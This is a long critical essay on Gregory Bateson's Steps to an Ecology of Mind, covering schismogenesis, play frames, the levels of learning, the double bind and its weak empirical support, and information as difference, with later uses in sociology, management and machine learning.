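# Gregory Bateson's Steps to an Ecology of Mind (1972): the essays and their reception

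## What the book contains and how it is arranged

*Steps to an Ecology of Mind* (1972), by Gregory Bateson, collects 34 dialogues, papers and lectures on anthropology, psychiatry, evolution and the theory of knowledge, with an introduction he wrote for the book. The pieces span about 35 years, and their subjects include Balinese temple offerings, schizophrenia, dolphins and DDT. Bateson held that one set of ideas connects them. He argued that minds, families, societies and ecosystems all depend on circuits, closed loops of causes in which the effects of an event travel back to where it began. In his view, people who act on one part of a loop without seeing the rest do unintended damage.

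Bateson (1904–1980) was an English anthropologist and the son of William Bateson, one of the founders of genetics. He took a degree in natural sciences at Cambridge before turning to anthropology. His first fieldwork, among the Baining of New Britain, was by his own account a failure. His second, among the Iatmul of New Guinea, led to the book *Naven* (1936). In the later 1930s he worked in Bali with the American anthropologist Margaret Mead, then his wife. After the Second World War he joined the Macy conferences, where mathematicians, engineers and social scientists developed cybernetics, the study of control and communication in machines and living things. From 1949 to 1962 he held the title of "Ethnologist" at a Veterans Administration hospital in Palo Alto, California, where he studied communication among psychiatric patients and their families. He then ran a dolphin laboratory in the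 Virgin Islands for about a year before moving in 1963 to the Oceanic Institute in Hawaii, where he studied communication in dolphins and other animals. He never held a regular post in a university anthropology department, and Levy and Rappaport (1982), in their obituary *Gregory Bateson (1904-1980)*, partly attribute his idiosyncratic path to that isolation.

### Selection, editions and parts

Mark Engel, Bateson's student for three years, helped him choose the pieces and wrote a preface addressed to younger readers. They included almost everything Bateson had written except books and extensive analyses of data, which were too long, and book reviews and controversial notes, which were too slight. Bateson kept the repetitions because he expected psychiatrists to read mainly the psychiatry and biologists the biology. Chandler, in San Francisco, published the book in 1972, and the Ballantine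 paperback followed in March of that year. Jason Aronson reissued it in 1987 with a new preface by Mary Catherine Bateson, an anthropologist and the daughter of Bateson and Margaret Mead. The University of Chicago Press reissued it again in 2000.

Part I contains seven conversations between a father and his young daughter. The next four parts follow four overlapping periods of Bateson's working life, and the essays within each part are in chronological order. Part II, on anthropology, opens with "Culture Contact and Schismogenesis" (1935) and includes "Bali: The Value System of a Steady State" (1949) and "Style, Grace, and Information in Primitive Art" (1967). Part III, the longest, covers learning, play, schizophrenia and alcoholism. Its best-known essays are "A Theory of Play and Fantasy"; "Toward a Theory of Schizophrenia", which introduced the double bind; "The Logical Categories of Learning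 and Communication"; and "The Cybernetics of 'Self'".

Part IV covers biology, with a dense paper on "The Role of Somatic Change in Evolution" and another on communication among dolphins and other mammals. Part V gives the general theory, in "Cybernetic Explanation", "Conscious Purpose versus Nature" and "Form, Substance, and Difference". Part VI applies that theory to public affairs. "Pathologies of Epistemology" was a talk to mental health workers, "The Roots of Ecological Crisis" was testimony to a committee of the Hawaii state senate, and Bateson wrote "Ecology and Flexibility in Urban Civilization" for a meeting with New York's city planners.

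Bateson wrote more than half the book in Hawaii, and he says he became fully conscious of what he had been doing across the essays only in late 1969, while writing "Form, Substance, and Difference". In the short comments that close Parts II to V, he therefore rereads the old essays in light of the new ones. In one comment he concedes that in 1935 he had not clearly grasped the importance of context, which by 1971 was close to the centre of his thought. He reprinted the 1935 paper unchanged, so readers can see how his ideas developed.

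### How a metalogue works

"Metalogue" is Bateson's word for a conversation whose form illustrates the problem it discusses. He admitted that only some of the seven metalogues in Part I do this. "Why Do Things Get in a Muddle?", which he wrote in 1948, is one that does.

The daughter asks why things get into a muddle by themselves, when people have to work to tidy them. Her father asks what she means by a muddle. They find that people mostly agree about what looks muddled but have their own ideas of what is tidy, so he changes the question to why things get into a state that this particular child calls "not tidy". She tells him her paint box belongs at one end of one shelf, and straight. When he shifts it slightly, she agrees it is still tidy, so it has a few tidy places, but only very few. The same is true of her doll and her shoes. He says things get untidy simply because more arrangements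 count as untidy than as tidy.

An example that is not in Bateson's text shows how rarely a room ends up tidy by chance. Suppose the child owns five things, each of which can lie in any of ten spots, and she accepts two of the ten as tidy for each thing. There are 10 × 10 × 10 × 10 × 10, or 100,000, possible arrangements, of which 2 × 2 × 2 × 2 × 2, or 32, are tidy. Someone who puts everything down at random will leave the room tidy about once in 3,000 tries. With ten things, the figure is about once in ten million.

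The conversation also gets into a muddle. The father describes a film in which shaken letters fall into place and spell DONALD, which works only because the film runs backwards. The daughter already knew that, but she wants to know why the camera has to be upside down, and she notices that the same letters spell OLD DAN. He loses the thread, curses the film people and starts again with tossed pennies. There are far more ways to leave a subject than to stay on it, and the talk holds together only because he keeps asking where they had got to. The daughter makes the sharpest point in the piece, that somebody has to say which arrangement they want before anyone can predict that stirring will spoil it. Order therefore depends on first choosing what to call orderly. An essay that only stated this conclusion would not have shown a child seeing it for herself.

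The father's reasoning holds only if the disturbance favours no arrangement over any other, an assumption he never states. Living things, however, keep themselves in very improbable arrangements, and most of the book is about how they do this.

### Data, fundamentals and the dormitive principle

The Introduction grew out of a problem Bateson had teaching an informal course to trainee psychiatrists at Palo Alto. Every year, after three or four sessions, they asked him what the course was about. One question he set them helped somewhat. He described a mother who regularly rewards her small son with ice cream for eating his spinach, and asked what else they would need to know to predict whether the boy will come to love or hate spinach, ice cream or his mother. The class found that all the missing information concerned the context of the mother's and son's behaviour.

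Bateson drew a diagram in three columns. The left column listed data, such as a film of an animal or a recorded remark. He stressed that data are always records of events, already selected and recoded by a person or an instrument. The middle column held what he politely called heuristic concepts, such as "ego", "anxiety", "instinct" and "intelligence". The right column held fundamentals. Some of these are true by definition, as in mathematics, and others are very general laws, such as the conservation of energy. Many more, including the laws of probability and Claude Shannon's theorems about information, are beyond sensible doubt but hard to assign to either kind. Bateson held that explaining something means mapping data onto fundamentals. He complained that behavioural scientists moved back and forth between the left and middle columns, and that fifty years of this had produced several hundred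 heuristic concepts but almost no new fundamentals.

Bateson uses the term "dormitive principle" for a concept that only renames what it was supposed to explain. The term comes from a comedy by Molière, in which a medical candidate says that opium puts people to sleep because it contains a *virtus dormitiva*, a sleep-making power. Bateson adds that the candidate also misplaces the cause, putting it inside the drug when sleep results from an interaction between the drug and the person. Saying that a child hits others because he is aggressive makes the same mistake. In Bateson's view, successful prediction does not justify such a concept, because one could spend a lifetime productively asking whether the dormitive principle is heat-stable, which fraction of the opium holds it and what its formula is.

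The example is less damning than Bateson thought. Chemists isolated morphine from opium in the early nineteenth century by asking more or less those questions, and research on morphine eventually led to the discovery of the brain receptors it binds to. A dormitive principle can be a useful placeholder if someone goes on to look for the mechanism. The resulting explanation is still of Bateson's kind, because it describes a fit between the drug and nerve cells rather than a power in the drug. His complaint therefore applies much more to stopping at the name than to starting with it.

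Bateson thought that behavioural science had so few fundamentals because its founders, including Freud, had tried to connect it to physics through energy. He thought they were right to want a connection to physics but wrong to choose energy. Energy has definite dimensions, mass multiplied by the square of velocity, and nobody measures "psychic energy" in those units. Behaviour also doesn't follow the energy supply in any simple way: an amoeba deprived of food becomes more active for a time. In "Cybernetic Explanation" Bateson points out that a billiard ball moves with the energy of whatever struck it, while a kicked dog moves with energy from its own metabolism and receives the kick as information. Explaining the dog's behaviour means explaining which of its possible responses that information selects. This requires the fundamentals that deal with form, pattern and information, which cybernetics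 had enriched in the previous thirty years.

This diagnosis is persuasive, though it sets a direction for research and supplies few results. Bateson acknowledged this, writing that the ecology of mind is a science that "does not yet exist as an organized body of theory or knowledge". He hoped to make it possible to ask meaningfully how ideas interact, which survive and what keeps a system of them stable.

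### Feedback, runaway and schismogenesis

Of the new fundamentals, Bateson made most use of feedback, the return of an action's effects to its source. Negative feedback corrects the action, as when a thermostat turns the furnace on because the room has cooled and off once it has warmed. Positive feedback amplifies the action, and where corrective feedback is missing or too weak, the result is runaway, or self-feeding escalation. In a footnote to the Bali essay, Bateson explains the difference with a chain of variables. If more of A brings more of B, more of B brings more of C, and so on back to A, the circuit escalates. If, in at least one link, more of one variable brings less of the next, the circuit corrects itself. (Strictly, the number of such links has to be odd, because two of them cancel out.) He adds that the same circuit may do either, depending on its load and timing.

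The corrective circuit is the missing piece of the muddle problem, because its response to a random disturbance is not random. Bateson writes that if a monkey at a typewriter produces good prose, one should look for a circuit that detects its mistakes and deletes them.

In the 1930s, before he had these words for escalating circuits, Bateson coined the term schismogenesis for progressive divergence between people or groups, each of whose behaviour provokes more of the other's. In the symmetrical kind, both sides do the same thing, as when boasting answers boasting. In the complementary kind, they do different things that fit together, as when one side's assertiveness invites submission, which invites further assertiveness. By Bateson's own standard, this explains a feud between two clans better than a dormitive explanation would, because it attributes the feud to the exchange between them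 rather than to a quarrelsome nature in either.

The 1935 paper is mostly a programme for research, and its examples are brief. Bateson saw the nations of Europe as being in an advanced stage of symmetrical schismogenesis, and the new dictators as men whose associates pushed them into ever greater pride. He thought the most urgent need was to study what holds such processes back. He guessed that a little of one kind of schismogenesis may steady a relationship dominated by the other, as when a squire plays cricket with his villagers once a year. He also suggested that groups that habitually trade sago for fish come to depend on each other, and that a common enemy unites rivals, though it creates a new rivalry with the enemy. He later said that he had lacked the concept of negative feedback, which he first met in 1942, when Warren McCulloch and Julian Bigelow were talking excitedly about it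 at a Macy Foundation meeting.

In the Bali essay, Bateson tried to express schismogenesis mathematically. Lewis Fry Richardson, a British physicist and meteorologist, had written equations for arms races in 1939. In Bateson's account of the equations for rivalry, country A arms at a rate proportional to (B − A), the amount by which B is ahead, and B does likewise. He took this as a first approximation to symmetrical schismogenesis. For complementary schismogenesis, he proposed the reverse term, (A − B). Whoever is ahead then pushes further ahead, while the other's actions become negative, which he interpreted as submission.

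The rivalry term taken alone does not produce a runaway, as a little arithmetic (not Bateson's) makes clear. Let A have 10 units of arms and B 6, and let each side change its stock every year by a tenth of the difference. A falls to 9.6, B rises to 6.4, and the two converge on 8. Bateson's reversed term does run away: A goes to 10.4 and B to 5.6, the gap widens by a fifth each year, and in the eighth year B drops below zero. For symmetrical escalation one needs the more familiar version of Richardson's model, in which each side reacts to the whole of the other's armament and not to the gap:

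dx/dt = ky − ax + g

dy/dt = lx − by + h

Here x and y are the two sides' arms, k and l measure how strongly each reacts to the other, a and b measure the restraint that cost and fatigue impose on each, and g and h are standing grievances. The system is unstable when kl is greater than ab. Suppose there are no grievances, both sides start at 10, and each reacts at 0.3 a year. If restraint is 0.2 on each side, kl is 0.09 and ab is 0.04, so both sides rise to 11 after one year and 12.1 after two, and more than double within eight. If restraint is 0.4, ab is 0.16, and both fall to 9 and then 8.1. Because the condition compares products, one very cautious side can keep the system stable even when its rival is eager to arm.

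Bateson doubted that human escalation follows a smooth exponential curve. He suspected that it builds to a climax, followed by a release, and that the hope of release helps keep people in a fight.

### Bali as a counter-case

If people everywhere tend towards cumulative contests, a society without them needs explaining. Bateson thought he and Mead had found such a society. He wrote that schismogenic sequences "were not found in Bali", though by the end of the essay he had softened this to "rare".

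Bateson began with childhood. A Balinese mother would start a small flirtation with her child, but just as the child grew excited and flung its arms round her neck, her attention would wander. If the child then threw a tantrum, she looked on, amused, or brushed it off without anger. He argued that the child learned to distrust any interaction that builds towards a climax. Adult life offered few openings for such interactions. Two men who quarrelled could register the quarrel with the Rajah's local representative and agree that whoever spoke to the other first would pay a fine, which kept the hostility at its present level. Nobody could compete for rank in the caste system or the village council. Villagers explained the old ditch round their settlement by comparing it to a ditch round a house, where someone who came to fight the owner would find the ditch and there would be no fight.

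The evidence does not fully support the conclusion. Much of it consists of an observer's impressions from the late 1930s, and Bateson concedes that the data do not indicate how the supposed learning worked. He also mentions that the Balinese kingdom of Karangasem set out to conquer the neighbouring island of Lombok in the early eighteenth century, and that a very different psychology of warfare must have accompanied this. If so, the same culture could support escalation when circumstances changed, and the explanation depends less on the character that mothers form in their children than on the institutions in force when he visited.

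His account of those institutions holds up better. He compared Balinese society with the games of strategy analysed by the mathematician John von Neumann, in which every player tries to maximise a single quantity such as money. He thought the Balinese did not behave this way. They saved pennies until they could spend lavishly on a ceremony, and the village treasury followed the rule that the village must not lose, which did not require it to accumulate money. He took from the cyberneticist Ross Ashby the principle that a complex system lasts only if nothing in it increases without limit, and that some parts must stay free to move so that others can stay put, as a tightrope walker constantly shifts his pole to keep his balance. In his view, Bali was busy with art and ritual for much the same reason, and stayed stable through continual change in no particular direction.

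Steadiness also had to be enforced to some extent. The only simple quantity Bateson saw driven upwards was the village's fine on a member who refused to pay. The fine began small, rose steeply with delay, and became enormous if he seemed to be defying the village. The village then excluded him until he gave in, after which the council might waive part of the fine.

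## Play, levels of learning and the double bind

In 1952 Bateson went to the Fleishhacker Zoo in San Francisco to see whether animals show any sign of knowing that their signals are signals. He watched two young monkeys play. Their moves resembled those of a fight, but it was obvious to him, and evidently to them, that they were not fighting. He reasoned that the monkeys could play only if they exchanged some signal equivalent to "this is play", and he based "A Theory of Play and Fantasy" (1955) on that inference.

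A monkey's playful nip resembles a bite and stands for one, but it does not signal hostility as a bite does. Something else in the monkeys' behaviour therefore has to show how to take the nip. This is metacommunication, communication about how to take other communication. The philosopher Bertrand Russell had devised a hierarchy of logical types to keep logic free of paradox, in which a class always stands one level above its members. Bateson placed the message "This is play" one level above the nips, chases and tumbles because it applies to the whole class of them.

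Bateson called the result a psychological frame, by analogy with the picture frame that separates a painting from the wallpaper. Frames can break down, as in the Andaman Islands, where two groups made peace by letting each side strike the other ceremonially. If someone mistook the ritual blows for real ones, the ceremony became a battle. A frame is also hard to change from inside. Two canasta players can stop, discuss the rules and start again under new ones, but Bateson argued that a therapist and patient cannot, because any proposal to change how they deal with each other is itself part of their dealings.

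Bateson also claimed that the play frame is a paradox, like the sentence "This sentence is false". His argument puts the message "all statements within this frame are untrue" inside the frame, where it applies to itself. His observations at the zoo do not require that step. A warrant that an actor waves on stage stands for a real warrant without authorising an arrest, and nobody finds this contradictory. Bateson himself noticed another gap in the argument, between "not all of these statements are untrue" and "none of them is untrue", and filled it by assuming that unconscious thought cannot tell the two apart. Even without the paradox, he was right that some animals, without language, can signal how they mean their other signals.

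### Four levels of learning

A monkey that can recognise play has learned something more general than any particular move. Bateson had called this deutero-learning, or learning to learn, since 1942. In "The Logical Categories of Learning and Communication", which he wrote in 1964 and extended in 1971, he placed it in a series of levels, ranked by the kind of error that trial and error corrects at each. The right-hand column below applies his definitions to the boy in his question about spinach and ice cream.

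| Level | What changes | The boy and the spinach |
|---|---|---|
| Learning 0 | Nothing. The response to a signal is fixed, right or wrong | He hears the call to dinner and comes |
| Learning I | The response, through correction of errors of choice within a fixed set of alternatives | He used to leave the spinach and now eats it |
| Learning II | The process of Learning I: the set of alternatives itself, or the way he divides experience into contexts | He comes to expect payment for anything unpleasant |
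| Learning III | The process of Learning II: the whole system of such sets | He becomes able to take up or drop expectations of that kind more easily |

Learning IV would be a change in Learning III, and Bateson thought that probably no adult organism on earth achieves it.

The same Learning I can go with very different kinds of Learning II, so knowing that the mother gives the boy ice cream when he eats his spinach does not settle whether he will love her. Much depends on what Bateson calls punctuation, the way a person divides a continuous exchange into episodes. If the boy sees the episode as starting with his mother's offer, the ice cream is her reward for his obedience. If he sees it as starting with his own refusal, the offer is her response to that, and he has learned that refusing makes her bargain. The events are consistent with both readings.

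For this reason Bateson expected Learning II to be very hard to undo, especially when it dates from infancy. Someone who believes that effort pays will respond to failure with more effort, and a magician does not give up magic because a spell fails. Bateson analysed words for character in the same way, describing one kind of fatalist as someone who behaves as though he had spent years as a subject in Pavlov's experiments, where the food arrives whatever the dog does.

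Learning II had good laboratory support. The psychologist Clark Hull found that people who memorised series of syllables improved from one session to the next, although remembering an old series could only have hindered them in learning a new one. Harry Harlow's rhesus monkeys applied what they had learned from one problem to similar ones. In reversal experiments, an animal learns what two signals mean, and the experimenter then repeatedly swaps the meanings. An animal that needs fewer trials after later swaps has learned something about swapping.

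Bateson had no such experiments for Learning III, and he called his account speculation. He thought Learning III sometimes happened in psychotherapy and religious conversion. He did give a usable criterion, which is that exchanging deep assumptions must become easier, as reversals do in reversal learning. Exchanging one assumption for another is not enough. Since he regarded the self as the sum of a person's Learning II, he concluded that Learning III would make the self in some sense irrelevant, and he warned that some who attempt it become psychotic. The cases he mentions cannot confirm these larger claims.

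### The double bind

In one laboratory procedure, Learning II harmed the animal. An experimenter trained it to tell an ellipse from a circle, then made the ellipse rounder and the circle flatter until it could no longer distinguish them. The trained animal became severely disturbed, but an untrained animal that had to guess from the start did not. Bateson argued that the trained animal mistook the kind of problem it faced, because the harness and the smell of the laboratory still marked the situation as one for telling shapes apart when it had become one for gambling.

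In "Toward a Theory of Schizophrenia" (1956), Bateson, Don Jackson, Jay Haley and John Weakland proposed that a human version of this predicament could produce schizophrenia. They thought the patients' central difficulty was in recognising what sort of message a message is. In an earlier talk, Bateson had described a patient who hears a woman behind a canteen counter ask what she can do for him, and who cannot tell whether she is offering coffee, inviting him to bed or threatening to do him in. The four authors asked what sort of upbringing would make such confusion a fitting response. Their answer was the double bind, with these ingredients:

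1. Two or more people, one of whom they call the victim.
2. Repeated experience, so that the victim comes to expect the pattern.
3. A primary negative injunction, which threatens punishment either for doing something or for not doing it.
4. A secondary injunction that conflicts with the first at a more abstract level and also carries a threat. Posture or tone of voice often conveys it, and it may amount to "do not see this as punishment".
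5. A tertiary injunction against leaving. In infancy, dependence on the parents is enough.
6. Eventually, a victim who sees the world in these terms, so that almost any part of the sequence can set off panic or rage.

They added that the victim cannot comment on the contradiction, which is how people ordinarily get out of one.

Bateson and his colleagues' best-known example of a double bind is a hospital visit. A young man who had largely recovered from an acute schizophrenic episode was glad to see his mother and put his arm round her shoulders. She stiffened, and when he took his arm away she asked, "Don't you love me any more?" He blushed, and she told him not to be so easily embarrassed and afraid of his feelings. He could stay with her only a few minutes more, and after she left he assaulted an aide.

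The mother's stiffening conveys the primary injunction, that he must not embrace her or she will withdraw. Her question conveys the secondary one, because it blames him for pulling back and so denies that she pulled back first. He risks losing her whether or not he shows affection. He could have escaped by remarking that she seemed uncomfortable when he put his arm round her, but the authors believed his dependence on her and his long training prevented it.

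The visit is weak evidence about the cause of schizophrenia. The son was already ill, so it can show at most what upset him that day. His mother may also have stiffened because he had recently been psychotic, in which case his illness caused the behaviour that was supposed to explain it. A single visit also cannot show that such encounters happened repeatedly. The four authors acknowledged that they had not tested their hypothesis statistically.

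### The porpoise that had to do something new

In "Double Bind, 1969" Bateson widened the theory, proposing that the same tangles could contribute to humour, art and poetry as well as to schizophrenia. He illustrated this with a porpoise (now called a rough-toothed dolphin).

The first animal, Malia, performed at Sea Life Park in Hawaii. Her trainers wanted to show audiences how training begins, so at each show they chose a new piece of behaviour, marked it with a whistle and rewarded it with fish. Behaviour that had earned fish at the last show earned nothing at the next. *Training for Variable and Innovative Behavior* (Pryor and Chase, 2014) reports that Malia began to invent behaviour. She coasted across the tank on her back with her tail in the air, and she swam upside down and drew lines in the silt with her fin. Guddemi (2023) explains that Bateson saw this as deutero-learning, because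 she had grasped that her relationship with the trainer required something novel, not merely different. The trainer, Karen Pryor, described the rule as "only things which have not been previously reinforced are reinforceable" (quoted in Kuczaj and Eskelinen).

The trainers then repeated the sequence with an inexperienced animal, Hou, and recorded 32 sessions. Early on, she leapt in front of the trainer and swam a large circle 25 times in twelve and a half minutes, without reward. Bateson reports that she spent much of each of the first fourteen sessions repeating whatever had last earned fish. Before the fifteenth she seemed very excited, and then she produced eight conspicuous behaviours, four of them new. Pryor and Chase date this burst to the sixteenth day, when Hou performed one flip 44 times and added three other responses that the trainers had not seen from her. Bateson writes that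 nobody had ever observed the four new behaviours in the species, but Pryor and Chase say that Hou stayed within the species' normal range and that only Malia went beyond it.

This matters because Hou's behaviour has simpler possible explanations than insight into a rule. Animals vary their behaviour more when rewards stop. Epstein (1987), in *Spontaneous Interconnection of Four Repertoires*, cites the porpoise experiment among studies of resurgence, the return of older behaviour when recently successful behaviour no longer works. If Hou's "new" movements were ordinary ones for her species, some may have been old habits coming back. Holth (2012), in *The Creative Porpoise Revisited*, questions, after a close reading of the original report, whether the trainers reinforced novelty itself. They could not keep to their plan because Hou needed rewards for old behaviour to keep going. The method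 does seem to work in general, however. According to *Training the Concept of Innovate in Dolphins* (2024), trainers have since taught animals of many species to be "creative".

Bateson concluded from the experiment that putting a mammal in the wrong about an important relationship causes it severe pain. Hou became so disturbed that the trainer repeatedly gave her fish she had not earned. He also concluded that an animal that gets through this may become more creative. The experiment makes the conflict between levels unusually easy to see, because repeating a behaviour earned Hou fish within a session but not from one session to the next. It is better evidence for Learning II than for a theory of mental illness, since Hou lost fish rather than a mother's love and the trainer was free to relieve her distress.

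### What happened when researchers looked for double binds

To test the theory that double binds cause schizophrenia, researchers must be able to recognise a double bind. In the mid-1960s, Ringuette and Kennedy examined whether people could do this, using letters that parents had written to hospital patients, some with schizophrenia and some without. They asked experts on the theory, trained clinicians and people with no relevant training to rate how far the letters contained double binds. Koopmans (1997), in *Schizophrenia and the Family*, reports that the experts agreed least, with a correlation between judges of .16, compared with .26 for the clinicians and .39 for the untrained. At .16, one expert's ratings account for less than 3 per cent of the variation in another's.

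Koopmans defends the theory by arguing that outsiders cannot know what a letter means within a family. That is a reasonable point about letters, but Bateson and his colleagues had themselves worked from therapists' reports and tape recordings of interviews. If outsiders cannot identify double binds, it is hard to see how those sources could have supported the theory.

Bateson's own reply was more radical. He said that the 1956 paper had been wrong to treat double binds as things that one could count, and compared them to the bats that a "bat-minded" man sees in an inkblot. The theory, he said, concerned tangles in the rules by which people make sense of messages, and nothing in it determined whether a given person would become a clown, a poet or a schizophrenic. This protects the theory from Ringuette and Kennedy, but if the theory fits any of those outcomes and observers need not agree on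 when a double bind has occurred, no finding about families can count against it.

Other researchers tried anyway, and Koopmans reviews some thirty of their studies. Loos observes in a thesis that each investigator seemed to define the double bind a little differently, which often made the results impossible to interpret. Berger gave patients and others thirty double-bind statements and asked how often their mothers had said such things. People with schizophrenia remembered more of them than college students did, but not significantly more than other patients. Hall and Levin reanalysed recordings from three earlier studies and found that words and manner clashed no more often in families with a schizophrenic member than in other families. Work on 15 families with a child in residential treatment gave some support, as mothers sent a higher proportion of conflicting messages to that child than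 to the rest of the family. But it included no healthy families for comparison.

Experimenters also created double binds in the laboratory. Smith asked students about ambiguous letters from mothers to daughters and punished them with bursts of noise, while the threat of losing course credit discouraged them from leaving. Ambiguity and punishment together made them more anxious than either did alone. Dush and Brodsky repeated this and also refused all requests for clarification, with similar results. On Koopmans's reading, contradictory demands cause anxiety when the outcome matters to people and they can neither comment on them nor leave. This finding supports Bateson, but it does not show that such demands cause schizophrenia, and no short experiment could show the effects of growing up with them.

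Koopmans, who is sympathetic to the theory, acknowledges that researchers had largely discarded it for lack of convincing support, although therapists kept the vocabulary. Twin and adoption studies have established that inherited differences contribute heavily to the risk of schizophrenia. Bateson accepted in 1969 that genes must play a part, but he complained that geneticists had not specified exactly what people inherit. Families do seem to affect the course of the illness, since patients who return from hospital to very critical or over-involved relatives relapse more often. Koopmans calls it a misconception that theories of this sort blame parents. The 1956 paper supports that criticism more than he allows, because it builds its account of the family around a mother who cannot bear closeness and simulates love to hide it.

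### Whether the theory needs Russell

Philosophers have a different complaint, that Bateson misused Russell. Russell's problem was the class of all classes that are not members of themselves, which is a member of itself if and only if it is not. He solved it by prohibiting any class from being a member of itself. This rule is about membership, and a message about another message does not have that message as a member. "That was a joke" refers to a remark without containing it. Likewise, a habit disposes someone to respond in certain ways but is not the set of those responses. People who mix levels in conversation are therefore not breaking any rule of Russell's.

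Self-reference is also harmless most of the time. "This sentence has five words" refers to itself and is true. Only special cases such as "this sentence is false" cause trouble, and even those seldom harm anyone who is free to ignore them. A double bind hurts its victim because someone he depends on makes contradictory demands of him, and those demands would hurt him whatever logicians decided about classes.

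Bateson conceded much of this. He called the analogy with logic partial and noted that logic has no time in it, whereas a computer given a paradox keeps oscillating between yes and no. He doubted that the theory of types applied to gestures, which cannot express "not". He also admitted that his hierarchy of levels was too simple, because statements about how the levels relate to one another do not belong to any of them.

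Bateson's best argument for levels of learning rests on a claim about rats that experiments can settle, not on a paradox. An experimenter can teach a rat to avoid a particular object by punishing it for investigating that object. The rat will go on exploring other objects, because the purpose of exploration is to find out which things are dangerous. Punishment therefore changes how the rat responds to one object without changing the broader category of behavior, exploration.

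### From frames to chatbots

The sociologist Erving Goffman took the term "frame" from Bateson's essay on play and made it the subject of *Frame Analysis* (1974). He extended it to rehearsals, ceremonies, confidence tricks and other situations in which people have to work out what is going on. Starting with play fighting, he asked how people model one activity on another but understand the two differently. Goffman made very little use of the paradox that Bateson thought essential.

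Chris Argyris and Donald Schön brought Bateson's concept of deutero-learning into management in *Organizational Learning* (1978). They call it single-loop learning when a firm corrects its mistakes but keeps its goals and norms, and double-loop learning when it revises the norms. They took the loops from Ross Ashby and used deutero-learning to mean an organisation's inquiry into how it learns. They treat this inquiry as deliberate and desirable, whereas deutero-learning in Bateson's sense happens to everyone, mostly unnoticed, and may leave people worse off.

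Yrjö Engeström gave Learning III a larger role than Bateson had. In *Learning by Expanding* (1987) he argued that people who face contradictory demands in their work can respond by redesigning the activity together. He thus turned what Bateson had described as a rare and dangerous change in a single self into a practical task for a group, which researchers can observe. It is doubtful that Bateson would have recognised this as Learning III.

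Machine "learning to learn" probably owes little directly to Bateson. In *Learning to Reinforcement Learn* (2016), Jane Wang and colleagues at DeepMind trained a neural network on many related tasks and then froze its connections. The network could still adapt to a new task through changes in its internal activity. They modelled one of their tests on Harlow's monkey experiments, which Bateson classed as Learning II, so both lines of work draw on the same psychological research. The network also fits Bateson's definition of Learning II well, because training across tasks changes how it adapts within one.

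Bateson thought it more useful to ask what level of learning a machine achieves than whether it learns at all. For the frozen network, the answer depends on how the trials are described. If the second trial counts as a repeat of the first, the network has changed its response, which is Learning I. If the first trial instead counts as part of the input to the second, the network has given a fixed response to a longer input, which is Learning 0. Bateson had noticed the same ambiguity in Pavlov's dogs, and concluded that the idea of learning depends on assuming that a context can occur twice.

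Brosnahan and Lipińska (2026), in *Speaking to No One*, use the 1956 double bind paper to explain why a small number of users develop delusions about a chatbot and keep them even when it denies having a mind. They argue that the chatbot's fluent, attentive replies encourage the user to treat it as someone, even though it says in the same replies that no one is there. A user who voices doubts gets another disclaimer in the same attentive tone, so the conversation continues without resolving the doubts. For a lonely user, stopping can feel like losing a person. In one of their examples, a user hears that the chatbot follows guidelines and concludes that it is hiding something.

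The contradiction Brosnahan and Lipińska describe is between what the chatbot's replies state and how they address the user, so it runs across levels, as Bateson required. Other ingredients are missing or weak. Nobody punishes the user for either interpretation, and the user can ask outright what the chatbot is. Only the user's own attachment prevents escape, and Brosnahan and Lipińska say most users have no difficulty treating the chatbot as a tool. They describe their argument as philosophical and do not test it. A test could begin as Ringuette and Kennedy did, by checking whether independent readers agree on which conversations contain a double bind.

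## Information, mind and the limits of conscious purpose

Play, learning and the double bind all depend on messages, but Bateson's essays on them leave open what a message carries. He answered this in a 1970 lecture, *Form, Substance, and Difference*. It starts from the saying "the map is not the territory" by Alfred Korzybski, who founded a movement to reform how people use language. Bateson asked what gets from the territory onto the map, and his answer was difference. On perfectly uniform ground, a surveyor could draw only the outer edge. Everything else on a map marks a change of some kind, such as in altitude, vegetation or population.

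Bateson defines information as "a difference which makes a difference". Differences are an unusual basis for a science because they are hard to locate and far too numerous. The paper in front of Bateson differed from the wood of the lectern, but the difference was not in the paper, in the wood or in the space between them. A piece of chalk differs from the moon, and each of its molecules could have been in countless other places. The senses respond to very few of these differences, and Bateson calls those few information. His definition therefore always refers to a receiver. For example, the rings in a tree stump are information to a forester but not to a beetle living in the wood.

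### Unsent letters and Shannon's bits

Bateson defines information as "a difference which makes a difference". Zero differs from one, so an absence can have effects. An unwritten letter can bring an angry reply, and an unfiled tax form can prompt the tax office to act. The missing form supplies no energy for this; the officials supply their own. An absence works this way only on someone ready to respond to it, such as a person who was expecting the letter.

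Bateson went too far in claiming that hard science cannot admit such causes. Some trains have a handle that applies the brakes when the driver stops pressing it. Engineers can describe the whole mechanism in physical terms, including the effect of the missing pressure. In the comment that follows the lecture, Bateson says more carefully that mental causes always conform to physical ones.

Claude Shannon's measure of information, published in 1948, also copes with absences. A message with probability p carries −log₂ p bits, and a source that sends many different messages carries on average

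H = −Σ p log₂ p

A letter drawn at random from an alphabet of 26 carries 4.7 bits, and a character drawn at random from a set of 4,096 carries 12. If a friend fails to write one month in eight, a month's silence carries 3 bits and a letter's arrival only about 0.2, because you were expecting it. The number of bits doesn't depend on whether the silence bothers you. A string of random letters carries more bits than a sentence of the same length, because no part of the string helps anyone guess the rest.

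Bateson's definition of information requires an effect on the receiver but offers no way to measure its size. Shannon's bit is a unit of quantity, like a litre, and the count is the same whether or not anyone responds. Bateson blurred this contrast by calling a "bit" a difference which makes a difference. The two accounts are closer in "Cybernetic Explanation", where Bateson says that "It is raining" creates a pattern linking the words to the raindrops, so that someone who hears the words can guess what is outside the window. Shannon's theory measures this kind of link as mutual information, which is how much knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another.

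The British physicist Donald MacKay had argued since the early 1950s for defining information by its effect on a receiver's readiness to act. Later writers credit him with the phrase "a distinction that makes a difference" and cite his collection *Information, Mechanism and Meaning* (1969). Bateson used his own version in a talk in August 1969, five months before the Korzybski lecture. Both men attended a Macy conference in 1951, so influence is possible. The dates of the slogans are too close to prove it, but MacKay has the better claim to the idea.

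### The tree, the axe and the stick

If information consists of differences passing along pathways, a mind can extend beyond the body. Bateson's example is a man felling a tree. The cut face of the tree affects his retina, which affects his brain, his muscles, the flight of the axe and then the cut face again. Each stroke corrects for the last, and the correction depends on the whole loop. But the man will say "I cut down the tree", as though a self inside him had acted on an object outside.

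Bateson considers a blind man finding his way with a stick, and asks whether the man's mind begins at the handle, at the tip or halfway up. He calls these nonsense questions because the stick is a pathway for differences. He would draw the boundary so that it does not cut any pathway needed to explain the behaviour in question. Explaining how the man walks therefore requires the man, the stick and the street, but the stick is no longer relevant when he sits down to lunch.

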